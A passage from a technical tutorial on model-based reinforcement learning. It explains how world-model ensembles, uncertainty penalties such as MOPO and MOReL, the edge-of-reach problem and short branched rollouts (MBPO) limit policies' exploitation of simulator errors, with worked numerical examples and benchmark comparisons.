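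The language model's mistakes can still mislead the policy. Training labels every step with the total reward still to come, and at test time the policy receives a high target and produces the actions that go with it. If the language model generated a bad trajectory with an undeserved high reward, the policy could learn to associate those actions with success. The pressure to exploit such errors is weaker than in Doom, because training doesn't keep searching for more trajectories like this.

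Higher temperatures also do more harm in this method than in the Doom experiment, because the language model generates the actions as well as the states and rewards. Raising the temperature therefore makes the actions that the policy imitates more erratic. In Doom, the temperature affected only the simulator's prediction of the next frame, and the policy chose its own actions.

A low temperature is safe here because generated data only supplements the real recordings. By default, there is half as much generated data as real data, and long trajectories return to recorded states every 50 steps. If the language model leaves out a rare event at a low temperature, the policy can still learn about it from the recordings. The Doom policy trained on imagined rollouts alone, so once fireballs disappeared from the simulator, it could not learn to dodge them.

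The method also generates four trajectories for each starting point and keeps the one that is most probable under the language model. Without this filter, success on the robot-arm tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.1%. The filter removes some of the same unlikely outcomes that a lower temperature would, so the best temperature might be even lower without it. Filtering therefore probably doesn't explain why the best temperature is so low.

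The two temperature scales may not match. Although the generator is a language model, it outputs states and actions as continuous numbers and is trained with a squared-error loss, which amounts to fitting a single Gaussian of fixed width. Its temperature therefore presumably controls the amount of noise around one prediction. In Doom, temperature also changed the weights of the five Gaussians, which affected how often a fireball appeared.

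## Model ensembles and uncertainty about the dynamics

Raising a world model's temperature makes all its predictions more random, including those it learned from thousands of examples. A correction for the model's lack of data would add uncertainty only where data are scarce. As the dice example showed, a single predicted distribution can look the same whether the environment is random or the model lacks data. Distinguishing the two requires several models, each of which could plausibly have produced the logged data.

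### Averaging over plausible dynamics

Many different functions fit a handful of recorded transitions. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, warned that a program that picks one of them makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, but makes them "with full confidence". Their own method, also called PILCO, uses a Gaussian process, which gives a probability to every function in a broad family and updates these probabilities with the data. For a new situation x, it produces an average prediction and a variance:

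σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σₑ²I)⁻¹k

Here k(x, x) is the variance before any data, the vector k lists how similar x is to each recorded situation, K is the matrix of similarities among those situations, σₑ² is the variance of the noise in the recordings, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the variance that the data remove. If there is one noiseless recording, and its similarity to x is c on a scale from 0 to 1, then a fraction 1 − c² of the original variance remains. This is 0% at the recording itself, 19% at c = 0.9 and 75% at c = 0.5.

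PILCO carries this uncertainty through the whole imagined rollout. It starts with a bell curve over the current state, computes the mean and variance of the next state, approximates the next state's distribution with a bell curve of that mean and variance, and repeats. It then adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost over these bell curves. On a real cart with a hanging pendulum, PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it after 17.5 seconds of experience, at most a tenth of what any earlier method in the comparison needed. In simulation, Deisenroth and Rasmussen also tried using only the model's average prediction, without its uncertainty. Learning failed because the first recordings contained no states near the goal and the model was overconfident there.

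Gaussian processes are hard to use on large datasets because the table K has a row and a column for every recorded transition. Computing with it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of transitions, so twice the data takes eight times as long. For the two million frames in the Doom log, the table would have four trillion entries. Chua and colleagues found that a Gaussian-process method slightly outperformed their own on a cart-and-pole task but was infeasible on their larger tasks. The usual Gaussian process also assumes that the dynamics are smooth, which is wrong when a robot's foot hits the floor.

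### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a small set of neural networks, often five, that represents the infinite family of functions that fit the data. The designer trains them all on the same log, but starts each from different random weights and presents the data in a different order. Their predictions must be similar where the log has plenty of data, but tend to differ elsewhere because the data don't constrain them.

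The cart's model has only one number to estimate, so members trained from different starting weights would all put the tipping rate at one in ten. Bootstrapping, which gives each member a resampled log, does make them disagree. The designer creates each log by drawing ten fast moves at random from the original ten, allowing repeats. The single recorded tip is missing from a member's log 35% of the time, appears once 39% of the time, and appears at least twice 26% of the time, so the members' tipping rates are mostly 0, 0.1 or 0.2. But if the original log contains no tips, as it does for 11% of engineers, no resampled log contains one either. Every member then estimates a rate of zero, and the ensemble shows no disagreement however small the log was.

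### Particles and two kinds of spread

Chua and colleagues' planner, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), uses resampling and also has each network output a distribution. It chooses an action as follows:

1. Resample the log five times and train a network on each version. Each network outputs a bell curve for the next state.
2. Make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each to one of the networks.
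3. Take a candidate sequence of actions and move every particle forward, drawing each next state from its network's bell curve.
4. Score the sequence by the average reward over the particles.
5. Try more sequences similar to the best ones, then carry out the first action of the winner and plan again.

One version of PETS gives each particle a new randomly chosen network at every step, while the other keeps the same network throughout. Switching networks lets their errors partly cancel, like the independent errors in the earlier example of pushing an object. Keeping the same network lets a lasting error build up, which is appropriate when the uncertainty is about something fixed, such as the friction of a floor. PILCO has the same weakness as switching because it treats its uncertainty like fresh noise at each step, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen admit can understate that uncertainty.

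Keeping the network also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The total variance of the particles splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within members + variance between the members' averages

An ensemble's uncertainty has two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that every member predicts, while epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement among the members about the average outcome.

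In tests on four simulated tasks, ensembles of networks that output distributions did best on all but the simplest task, and single networks that output one prediction did worst. Overall, a single network that output a distribution ranked above an ensemble of networks that each output one prediction. The results support representing both randomness in the dynamics and ignorance due to limited data, but they don't show that ignorance mattered more. Switching between networks during an imagined trajectory, rather than keeping the same one, made little difference.

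### ME-TRPO

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera et al., 2018) uses an ensemble of dynamics models to train a policy instead of to plan, and documents the problems that arise without the ensemble.

Kurutach and colleagues' baseline was online training with a single neural network as the world model. It worked on simple tasks but was highly unstable on harder ones, partly because of how it improved the policy. It traced the effect of each action back through the model over many steps, and the resulting signals tended to explode or vanish. Kurutach and colleagues switched to TRPO, a standard method that uses the model only as a simulator and limits how much each update can change the policy. This made training much more stable, but the policy still exploited the model. On a simulated swimming robot, the policy's score in the model rose towards the end of each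 round of policy training while its actual score fell.

The usual defences against overfitting didn't solve model exploitation. Held-back transitions come from the same log as the training data, so they miss the unfamiliar situations that training pushes the policy towards. Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping training when the policy no longer improved from a separate set of starting states. That helped only partly, because the same model still computed the score and tended to repeat its mistakes.

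ME-TRPO changes the procedure in three places:

- It trains several networks on the same data, with different starting weights and data order but no resampling.
- At every imagined step, it picks one of the networks at random to predict the next state.
- After every five policy updates, it scores the new policy separately in each network. Training continues as long as the score has improved in more than 70% of them, which means at least four out of five.

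If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, the round ends. The program then collects more real data (3,000 steps per round, or 6,000 for the humanoid) and refits all the networks.

Kurutach and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots: a swimmer, a snake, a hopper, an ant, a half-cheetah and a humanoid. It performed about as well as leading model-free methods, using roughly a hundredth of the real data. They also compared ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks with a single network. Performance kept improving as they added networks, most noticeably for the half-cheetah and the ant, whose dynamics are harder to learn. Fresh data in each round also corrects the networks' mistakes, so these results don't show how well an ensemble would work with a fixed log.

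Picking a random network at every step was the most reliable of the sampling methods tested. Using the mean or median of the five predictions did not prevent overfitting, and performance on the half-cheetah fell late in training. Keeping one network for a whole episode still let the policy exploit individual networks. This need not conflict with the argument for keeping the network in PETS, because the two choices serve different purposes. Suppose a trick works only if one particular network makes the same mistake ten steps in a row. If each episode uses one of five networks throughout, the trick works in one episode in five. If the network is picked at random at every step, it works about once in ten million attempts. Switching understates how far a lasting error could carry the robot, but it is very effective against tricks that depend on one network.

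Stopping each round based on the policy's real score, which would normally be unavailable, was not the best rule because it was too cautious. The policy explored less, and the networks learned from poorer data.

### Five estimates of one gamble

In the safe-or-risky example, the safe action gives 5 points and the risky one gives 10 with a real probability of 0.3. Suppose the five networks in an ensemble estimate that probability as 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimated values of the risky action are then 6, 2, 5, 3 and 4 points. Their average is 4, so the safe action is the better choice. An engineer who had trained only the first network would have chosen the risky action and scored 2 points less on average.

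The variance between the five values is 2, and the average variance within members is 22, for a total of 24. (With only four particles per member, as in PETS, luck in the draws would add more to the first figure than the disagreement itself, so it is better to compare the members' predicted averages directly.)

Now suppose all five members give 0.6. The average is 6, so training selects the risky action, whose actual score is 3. The total variance is still 24, but all of it is within members, so disagreement between them can't reveal the error. ME-TRPO's voting rule would not help, since switching from safe to risky improves the score in every member.

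Even when the members do disagree, averaging over them only weakens an exploit. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, the average value is 5.2 and the risky action is chosen, although three of the five members rate it below the safe one. A large enough mistake can have the same effect even if only one member makes it. If one member predicts a nonexistent reward of 100 points and the others predict nothing, the average is 20, which is still higher than the safe action's 5. To prevent these choices, the training procedure has to use the disagreement as well as the average. ME-TRPO's vote does this in a limited way, since it would reject a switch that scores better under only two of the five members. Other methods subtract a penalty from the reward where the members disagree.

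### Errors that all members share

If the members' errors have standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of an average over B members has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/B).

In the earlier 100-policy example, the model error had a standard deviation of 80 points. If the ensemble members' errors were independent, averaging five members would cut this to 36 points, and averaging 20 would cut it to 18. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, five members would cut it only to 62 and 20 members to 58, and adding more could not bring it below 57. Averaging can't remove the error that all members share, and this shared error doesn't make them disagree.

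Ensemble members share errors because they learn from the same log, and usually have the same design and inputs. If the camera can't see an obstacle, none of the five networks can learn to predict the collision. If risky attempts happened to succeed unusually often in the log, the members will all tend to overestimate the chance of success. Training each member on a different resample of the log helps only a little. If the log records six wins in ten risky attempts, the members' estimates would vary, but their average would still be about 0.6.

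Disagreement between ensemble members can also depend on settings unrelated to the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a linear model with more parameters than recorded examples. Let α be the standard deviation of the random starting weights and τ₀ the standard deviation that a prior belief would assign to the true weights. The variance between members is then (α/τ₀)² times the correct epistemic variance. Halving α therefore cuts the estimated epistemic variance to a quarter, even though the data are the same. If training instead determines the predictor completely, the members become identical even if real epistemic uncertainty remains.

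### Whether disagreement predicts error

Disagreement could be used to rank predictions by reliability or to estimate how large their errors are. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both uses on a published world model of a four-legged robot, whose designers use the disagreement among five members as a penalty in training. Over 100 imagined steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. Both grow with time, but this only partly explains the correlation, since disagreement predicted error better than the step number did.

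The spread between ensemble members was far too small. If it were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of the true values would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. Multiplying the spread by a constant doesn't fix this, because the factor needed to reach 68% rises from 6.6 at the first step to 31 at step 100.

The ensemble is overconfident partly because its five members share 89% of their parameters. The published code also averages their predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all of them, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. In models that he trained, three fully separate networks reached 48%, compared with 42% for five that shared a trunk, but even the separate networks were overconfident. The tests used one robot and one dataset,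 and Singh didn't train a policy, so they don't show how much the understated uncertainty would reduce real reward.

The evidence is less encouraging for latent world models, which compress images into a short internal code and predict the next code. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type used in Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. They trained five extra networks to predict the next code and measured how much these networks disagreed over imagined rollouts of 50 steps. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high, as it should, but quickly fell to the level of familiar states while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing.

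Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined rollouts drifting towards situations that are common in the training data. A rollout that starts with a robot losing its balance might turn into one of normal running. The networks make similar predictions about normal running, so disagreement is low, even though the real robot would have fallen. The model also overestimated rewards on average, probably because common situations in a trained agent's data are often successful ones. They present the drift as an observation, based partly on two-dimensional pictures of the internal codes, rather than as an established mechanism. But their measurements directly show the mismatch between disagreement and error.

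Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that how well disagreement predicts model error depends on the actions. For five visual world models of the half-cheetah, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.68 when the actions came from a task policy and 0.03 when they were random. This is a serious problem for preventing exploitation, because a warning of model error is most useful when a policy starts to act differently from the training data. Disagreement did better in two other model families, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for the half-cheetah models but made it slightly worse for the other two families.

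### The cost of several copies

Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. ME-TRPO took between 10 hours and four and a half days per task on a single graphics processor, mostly to train the ensemble, even though each network had only two hidden layers. Video world models can have billions of parameters, and *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes ensembles of such models as generally intractable.

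Dropout can replace a full ensemble and takes less computation. Wellmer and Kwok used it to get many slightly different simulators from one network. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) note in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread dropout produces depends heavily on the dropout rate and the size of the network. Sharing a trunk between ensemble members also saves computation, but Singh measured a loss of disagreement between them.

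Mei and colleagues instead train a small extra network, called a probe, to read the video model's internal activity and predict which parts of each frame will be accurate. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attach a similar probe in *ConfAL-WM* and use it to decide which recordings to train on next. Their probe has 8.2 million parameters, whereas four more copies of their 2.33-billion-parameter video model would have added over nine billion.

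A probe learns from the model's errors on recorded videos, so it can recognise mistakes that several copies of the model would share, as long as similar mistakes occur in the recordings. However, it gives low confidence to both random and unfamiliar outcomes, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The correlation between confidence and error was modest, at −0.37 for one version of Mei and colleagues' probe and −0.17 for another (a perfect probe would be close to −1). In trials with a real robot, the probe highlighted invented objects and distortions under unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds. But its confidence is guaranteed to be correct only in situations like the training data, a limitation that the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds in these methods generally. A policy that exploits the model would tend to leave those situations.

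### What disagreement can detect and temperature can't

Temperature only rescales a model's existing distribution, so it depends on that distribution being sensible. For example, a variance of zero is still zero at τ = 1.3. Chua and colleagues found that a single network's predicted variance is arbitrary on unfamiliar inputs, where it sometimes collapsed to zero or grew enormously. They had to keep the variance within the range found in the training data.

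The earlier model was wrong about a position by a whole unit, yet its standard deviation was only 0.0114 even at τ = 1.3. Suppose it predicts 0, and four other models with the same standard deviation predict 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and −0.1. The standard deviation between the five predictions is 0.43, nearly 40 times as large. A policy that trains with a randomly chosen member of this ensemble at each step would encounter that spread, but almost none where the members agree. Switching members therefore acts like raising the temperature only where they disagree.

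If all five models predict 0, the ensemble is no better than one model. Raising the temperature can still help if the exploit needs precise control. Neither method helps with the cart whose log contains no tips.

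## Penalising or ending rollouts where the model is unsure

Averaging over an ensemble only weakens an exploit. Pessimistic methods go further by lowering the simulated reward wherever the simulator's predictions may be wrong. This makes the virtual score a cautious estimate, so a policy gains little by moving into situations that are rare in the log.

Penalising or ending uncertain rollouts matters most in offline training, where, as *MOPO* notes, no new data will correct the model's mistakes. If the policy still exploits those mistakes when training ends, it will be deployed with that behaviour.

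### From an error bound to a penalty

MOPO (short for model-based offline policy optimisation) subtracts a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about action a in state s, and λ sets the price of that uncertainty. The penalty comes from an exact formula for the score gap. Let V(s) be the policy's average real return from state s onwards. Let G(s, a) be the average of V over the next states that the model predicts, minus its average over the next states that really follow. Then

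virtual score − actual score = γ E[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E averages over rollouts in the model.

To see why, we can run the policy in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment after that. The result is the actual score when j = 0 and approaches the virtual score as j grows. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a predicted one, which changes the score by γʲ⁺¹ times the average G at that step. Summed over all j, these changes equal the gap between the virtual and actual scores.

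G depends on real returns, so nobody can calculate it offline, but it has a simple upper bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so G is at most δ/(1−γ), where δ is the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. If u is never smaller than δ, setting λ = γ/(1−γ) makes the penalties at least as large as the gap, so no policy's penalised score is higher than its real score.

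The paper's guarantee follows in a few steps. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised score, π any other policy, and ε(π) the discounted total of u that π collects in the model on average. The actual score of π̂ is at least its penalised score, which is at least the penalised score of π. That in turn is at most 2λε(π) below the actual score of π, since the penalty takes off λε(π) and the model may underrate π by as much again. So

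actual score of π̂ ≥ actual score of π − 2λε(π).

The policy that collected the log should have a small ε, so the trained policy should do about as well or better. The guarantee is too weak to ensure that training finds any much better policy that lies far from the data.

The theoretical penalty can be much larger than necessary. In the earlier example, a machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks, and the model misses its 1% chance of breaking. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99 and u is 0.01, so the penalty is 0.99 per step. This cuts the virtual score from 100 to 1, although the actual score is about 50. The bound assumes that a wrong prediction could lose 100 points, the most that any state could be worth. A working machine is really worth about 50, so half the penalty would have been enough.

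### The penalty in practice

Measuring δ would require the real transition probabilities, so MOPO uses a substitute, u. It trains an ensemble whose members each predict a normal distribution, and sets u to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. This measures predicted randomness rather than disagreement between members, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. MOPO therefore penalises an action with an inherently random outcome, however much data the log contains. *MOPO* states that the estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and leaves λ for the user to choose.

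The penalty made the most difference when the policy had to leave the recorded behaviour. In one test, the log showed a simulated cheetah running, but the new reward also counted jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO averaged 4,017, while the same method without a penalty averaged −981 and varied greatly between runs. A penalty based on the ensemble's disagreement gave 3,577. On a log of ordinary running with the original reward, the penalty changed almost nothing (6,406 with it, 6,409 without).

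There was also a limit to how far the policy could depart from the recorded data. Trained on recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, MOPO learned to run at an angle of 30 degrees and scored higher for that direction than the best recorded episode. At 60 degrees it scored 841, while the best recorded episode scored 1,954.

### A state with no way out

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed a stricter version in the same month. They divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most a small threshold α. Any unknown pair sends the imagined rollout to an extra state, HALT, which it cannot leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.

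In practice, a state-action pair counts as unknown when the predictions of any two of four ensemble members differ by more than a chosen threshold. This test has the usual weaknesses of using disagreement as a warning sign, mainly that it misses errors the members share.

Their guarantee limits the planning loss. If rewards lie between −R and R, the loss is at most

ε + 4RD/(1−γ) + 4γRα/(1−γ)² + (2R/(1−γ)) E[γᵀ].

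The first term, ε, is how far training falls short of the best policy in the pessimistic model. D is the error in the distribution of starting states, and T is the step at which the best real policy first takes an unknown action. More data shrinks D and α, but doesn't shrink the last term if the data never covers what the best policy does. At γ = 0.99, if that policy first leaves the known region at step 100, the last term is 37% of the range of possible returns. If it leaves at step 500, the term is under 1%. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

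The term with α is also large unless α is very small. At γ = 0.99, an α of 0.005 makes it about as large as the whole range of returns, so the guarantee isn't useful for a model with ordinary errors.

MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy pass briefly through unfamiliar states and return to familiar ones, whereas MOReL ends the rollout at the first unknown step. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in unfamiliar regions, but gives zero reward afterwards instead of a negative one. Zero reward penalises the policy only if it would otherwise have earned a positive reward. In a task that subtracts a point for every step until the robot finishes, the policy would have an incentive to end the rollout early.

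### Benchmark results since 2020

Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. In its own comparison, MOPO had the highest average on six of the twelve locomotion datasets. However, on one hopper dataset that included expert play, it scored 24, while imitating the recorded actions scored 112. In Kidambi and colleagues' later comparison, MOReL averaged 64.4 over twelve datasets, compared with 54.9 for the best method without a world model and 36.6 for MOPO.

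Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a learned model with no safeguard. Performance in the real environment rose at first, then fell on three of four robots after a few hundred updates. With the halting state, performance kept improving, and the score in the pessimistic model never rose much above the real score.

According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), MOReL's published code has no HALT state, uses a very different negative reward from the one in the MOReL paper, and sets a minimum rollout length that the MOReL paper doesn't mention. It is therefore hard to say which part of the method accounts for its results.

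By 2025 the locomotion scores were much closer together. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists averages of 83.6 for the best pessimistic method with a world model, 70.3 for MOPO and 76.0 for a strong method without a world model. The paper's own method, NEUBAY, has no penalty and averages 80.1. These scores use newer datasets, so the figures for MOPO aren't comparable with those from 2020.

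Results outside locomotion are worse. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) retested ten methods on nine datasets and counted the real episodes used for tuning. On every non-locomotion dataset, MOPO, MOReL and a third world-model method did worse than imitation, however many tuning episodes they were allowed. The world models were only part of the problem, because keeping MOPO's model but changing how the policy learned from it produced a method that beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest.

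### Choosing the penalty without real tests

In the safe-or-risky example, model A values the risky action at 6 points when it is really worth 3, so training chooses it over the safe action, which is worth 5. A penalty of 2 cuts the 6 to 4, so training chooses the safe action and the actual score rises from 3 to 5. The penalty corrects the choice even though the penalised value of 4 is still above the risky action's real value of 3. A true lower bound would take a penalty of 3, because the model overstates the probability of a win by 0.3 and a win is worth 10 points.

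If the real chance of winning had been 0.6, as the model predicted, the same penalty would have lowered the expected score by 1 point, because training would have replaced an action worth 6 with one worth 5. The log and the ensemble could be identical in both cases, so the right penalty depends on information the simulator doesn't contain. An engineer who puts probability q on the model being right, and 1−q on the real chance being 0.3, should value the risky action at 3 + 3q. Penalising it gives a higher expected score if q is below two thirds.

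An engineer can't choose the penalty weight λ by maximising the virtual score, because raising λ never raises the best penalised score. Tuning it this way would always set it to zero.

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by testing in the real environment. The MOPO team chose λ for each dataset by the trained policy's final performance there, and ended up with values from 0.5 to 5. Jackson and colleagues object that a method tuned this way is no longer purely offline, and that papers seldom report how many real episodes the tuning took. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings of NEUBAY in the same way. They also added penalties of different sizes to it, measured in multiples of the average uncertainty in the log:

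| λ | 12 locomotion datasets | 4 maze datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 12.0 |

A small penalty makes no difference to the locomotion average but ruins the maze results. The averages also don't show large gains on individual datasets, such as one hopper dataset where the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Different datasets need different values of λ, so an engineer can't simply copy the value from a similar task.

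A few real episodes would help, though less reliably than one might expect. Jackson and colleagues simulated choosing among eight trained policies, where each test was one noisy episode. On some datasets the choice at first got worse as the number of tests grew, because some policies had a lower average score but a higher best score, and one lucky episode made them look better than they were. When even a few real episodes are too dangerous, the choice of λ has to depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A hospital where a wrongly chosen risky treatment could kill a patient has reason to accept many missed improvements.

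### The edge-of-reach problem

If penalties work by discouraging model exploitation, they should become unnecessary as the model improves. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the extreme case by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones and keeping everything else the same. The penalty vanished because there was no uncertainty left, and performance collapsed on most datasets.

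The cause lies in how these methods use short rollouts. They start from recorded states and typically run for only one to five steps, so they rarely reach the end of an episode. To account for later rewards, training also fits a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's action there. Some states come up only on the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. They appear in the updates as s′ but never as s, so other estimates depend on their values although training never corrects them.

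In the example of the cart in the aisle, suppose every recorded state is on square 0, the cart can only roll slowly, and rollouts last two steps. Training updates the values of squares 0 and 1, but square 1 takes its value from square 2, which is not updated because no rollout continues from it. If the untrained network happens to give square 2 a value of 7, then with γ = 0.9 square 1 gets 6.3 and square 0 gets 5.7, although the highest possible return is 1. With several actions available, training favours whichever leads to the most overrated state. The network's estimates for neighbouring states also tend to rise together, so raising square 1's value can raise square 2's, which then raises square 1's further.

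The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalty method at the time, with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. Each score is an average over three datasets for one robot. RAVL has no penalty on the dynamics. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, which holds down the values of states that training never updates.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
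| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The paper says that existing methods "completely fail" without model error, which is true for the walker but overstated for the Half-Cheetah. The drop comes from error in the value function. It can't be model exploitation, because the true dynamics have no mistakes to exploit and every policy's virtual score equals its actual score.

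Sims and colleagues argue that this is also the main problem when the model is learned. Without a penalty, estimated values passed 10¹⁰, which would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the rewards in the learned model were below 10 and no higher than the real ones. In a small test environment with true dynamics, they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were about 0.4% of the states in training, and the failure disappeared. They conclude that penalties such as MOPO's have worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states both become more common far from the data. MOPO's penalty correlated modestly with the spread of RAVL's value estimates, at 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

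RAVL's results with learned models are the best evidence for this view, since it nearly matches MOBILE without penalising model error. But its low value estimates far from the data may also happen to discourage some exploitation, just as uncertainty penalties happen to discourage edge-of-reach states. The reward comparison covers only short rollouts, in which a model's errors have little time to build up. Sims and colleagues say that the models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate and that both problems may occur together elsewhere. In their tests on tasks with camera images, RAVL did better with an uncertainty penalty than without one.

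The edge-of-reach problem also can't explain the Doom results, because Ha and Schmidhuber's search used no value function and scored whole imagined episodes. Its policies still learned to prevent fireballs in the simulator that the real game would have fired. More narrowly, the edge-of-reach finding means that engineers shouldn't assume the world model is to blame when a method with short rollouts fails offline, and that a benchmark gain from a penalty isn't proof that the penalty prevented exploitation.

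In NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues accept this diagnosis but let rollouts run until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log. Rollouts often last hundreds of steps, so the untrained value estimate at the end has little weight. At γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.006 after 512. When they lowered the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, the locomotion average fell from 80.1 to 22.5 and value estimates rose sharply. MOReL avoids this problem because its halting state has a fixed low value, whereas NEUBAY still relies on an estimate of the return after the cutoff.

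### Robust and optimistic alternatives

A penalty charges for every uncertain prediction, even one that can't affect the score. If an ensemble can't predict the static on a television, a penalty on its disagreement will discourage the policy from facing the screen. Robust optimisation instead scores each policy in every plausible model and keeps the lowest result:

max over π of min over m of J_m(π),

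where J_m(π) is the score of policy π in model m. Static that doesn't change any reward then makes no difference. In the earlier ensemble whose average favoured the risky action with a value of 5.2, the lowest estimate is 2, so the robust choice is the safe action. The drawback is that a single overly gloomy member can veto a good action.

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove that such a worst-case method can compete with any policy that the log covers, if the true dynamics are among the models it considers. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) avoids listing the models by training a single model adversarially, altering its transitions to lower the policy's score. RAMBO averages 68.9 in Ni and colleagues' table, slightly below MOPO. The method in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) has the best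 D4RL average in that paper's own comparison, so the worst-case approach is still competitive.

NEUBAY averages over models instead of taking the worst case, and gives the policy a memory so it can adapt in use. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The logged data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty for uncertainty keeps the policy on that machine forever, even if the other pays out 90% of the time. A policy trained across many guesses about the second machine learns to try it briefly and stay if it pays well. The policy loses a little reward by trying the second machine when it is worse, and this approach is acceptable only if the first few real attempts can safely go wrong.

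Optimism reverses the sign of the penalty and steers the policy towards uncertain actions to learn about them. Kidambi and colleagues note that older algorithms such as R-MAX also divided situations into known and unknown, but not to encourage pessimism. R-MAX treats unknown actions as if they earned the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps trying them until they are known. If an online agent tries the risky action 20 times and the real chance of winning is 0.3, it gives up 40 points on average, and about 95% of the time it wins fewer than half the attempts. If the chance is 0.6, the agent has found an action worth an extra point per attempt on average. Offline, the same optimism would lead the policy to choose the risky action without ever getting the results that could correct it.

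An agent can also switch from one approach to the other. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a fixed log and uses estimates of epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration once real interaction begins. The kind of uncertainty matters because an agent using MOPO's u as an exploration bonus would keep returning to actions whose outcomes are random.

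## Short rollouts, fresh real data and how far ahead a model can be trusted

A penalty discourages a policy from entering states where the model may be wrong. Engineers can also limit how far rollouts stray into such states by starting each one from a real recorded state and running it for only a few steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used method based on this idea, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation).

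### Many short rollouts instead of a few long ones

Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated Doom could run for 2,100 steps without a single new frame from the game. MBPO trains online and repeats three steps:

1. The policy takes one step in the real environment, and the program adds the transition to the log.
2. The program draws 400 states at random from the log and runs the current policy from each of them for k steps in the model.
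3. The program updates the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined transitions.

It also refits the model, typically every 1,000 real steps. The model is an ensemble of seven networks, and a randomly chosen network makes each prediction. The policy learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that also trains a value function.

An episode may last 1,000 steps, but no prediction is more than k steps from a real state. Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts, because each branches off from real experience. With k = 1, they amount to Dyna, a scheme Richard Sutton proposed in 1990.

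### Why the first bound recommends no model at all

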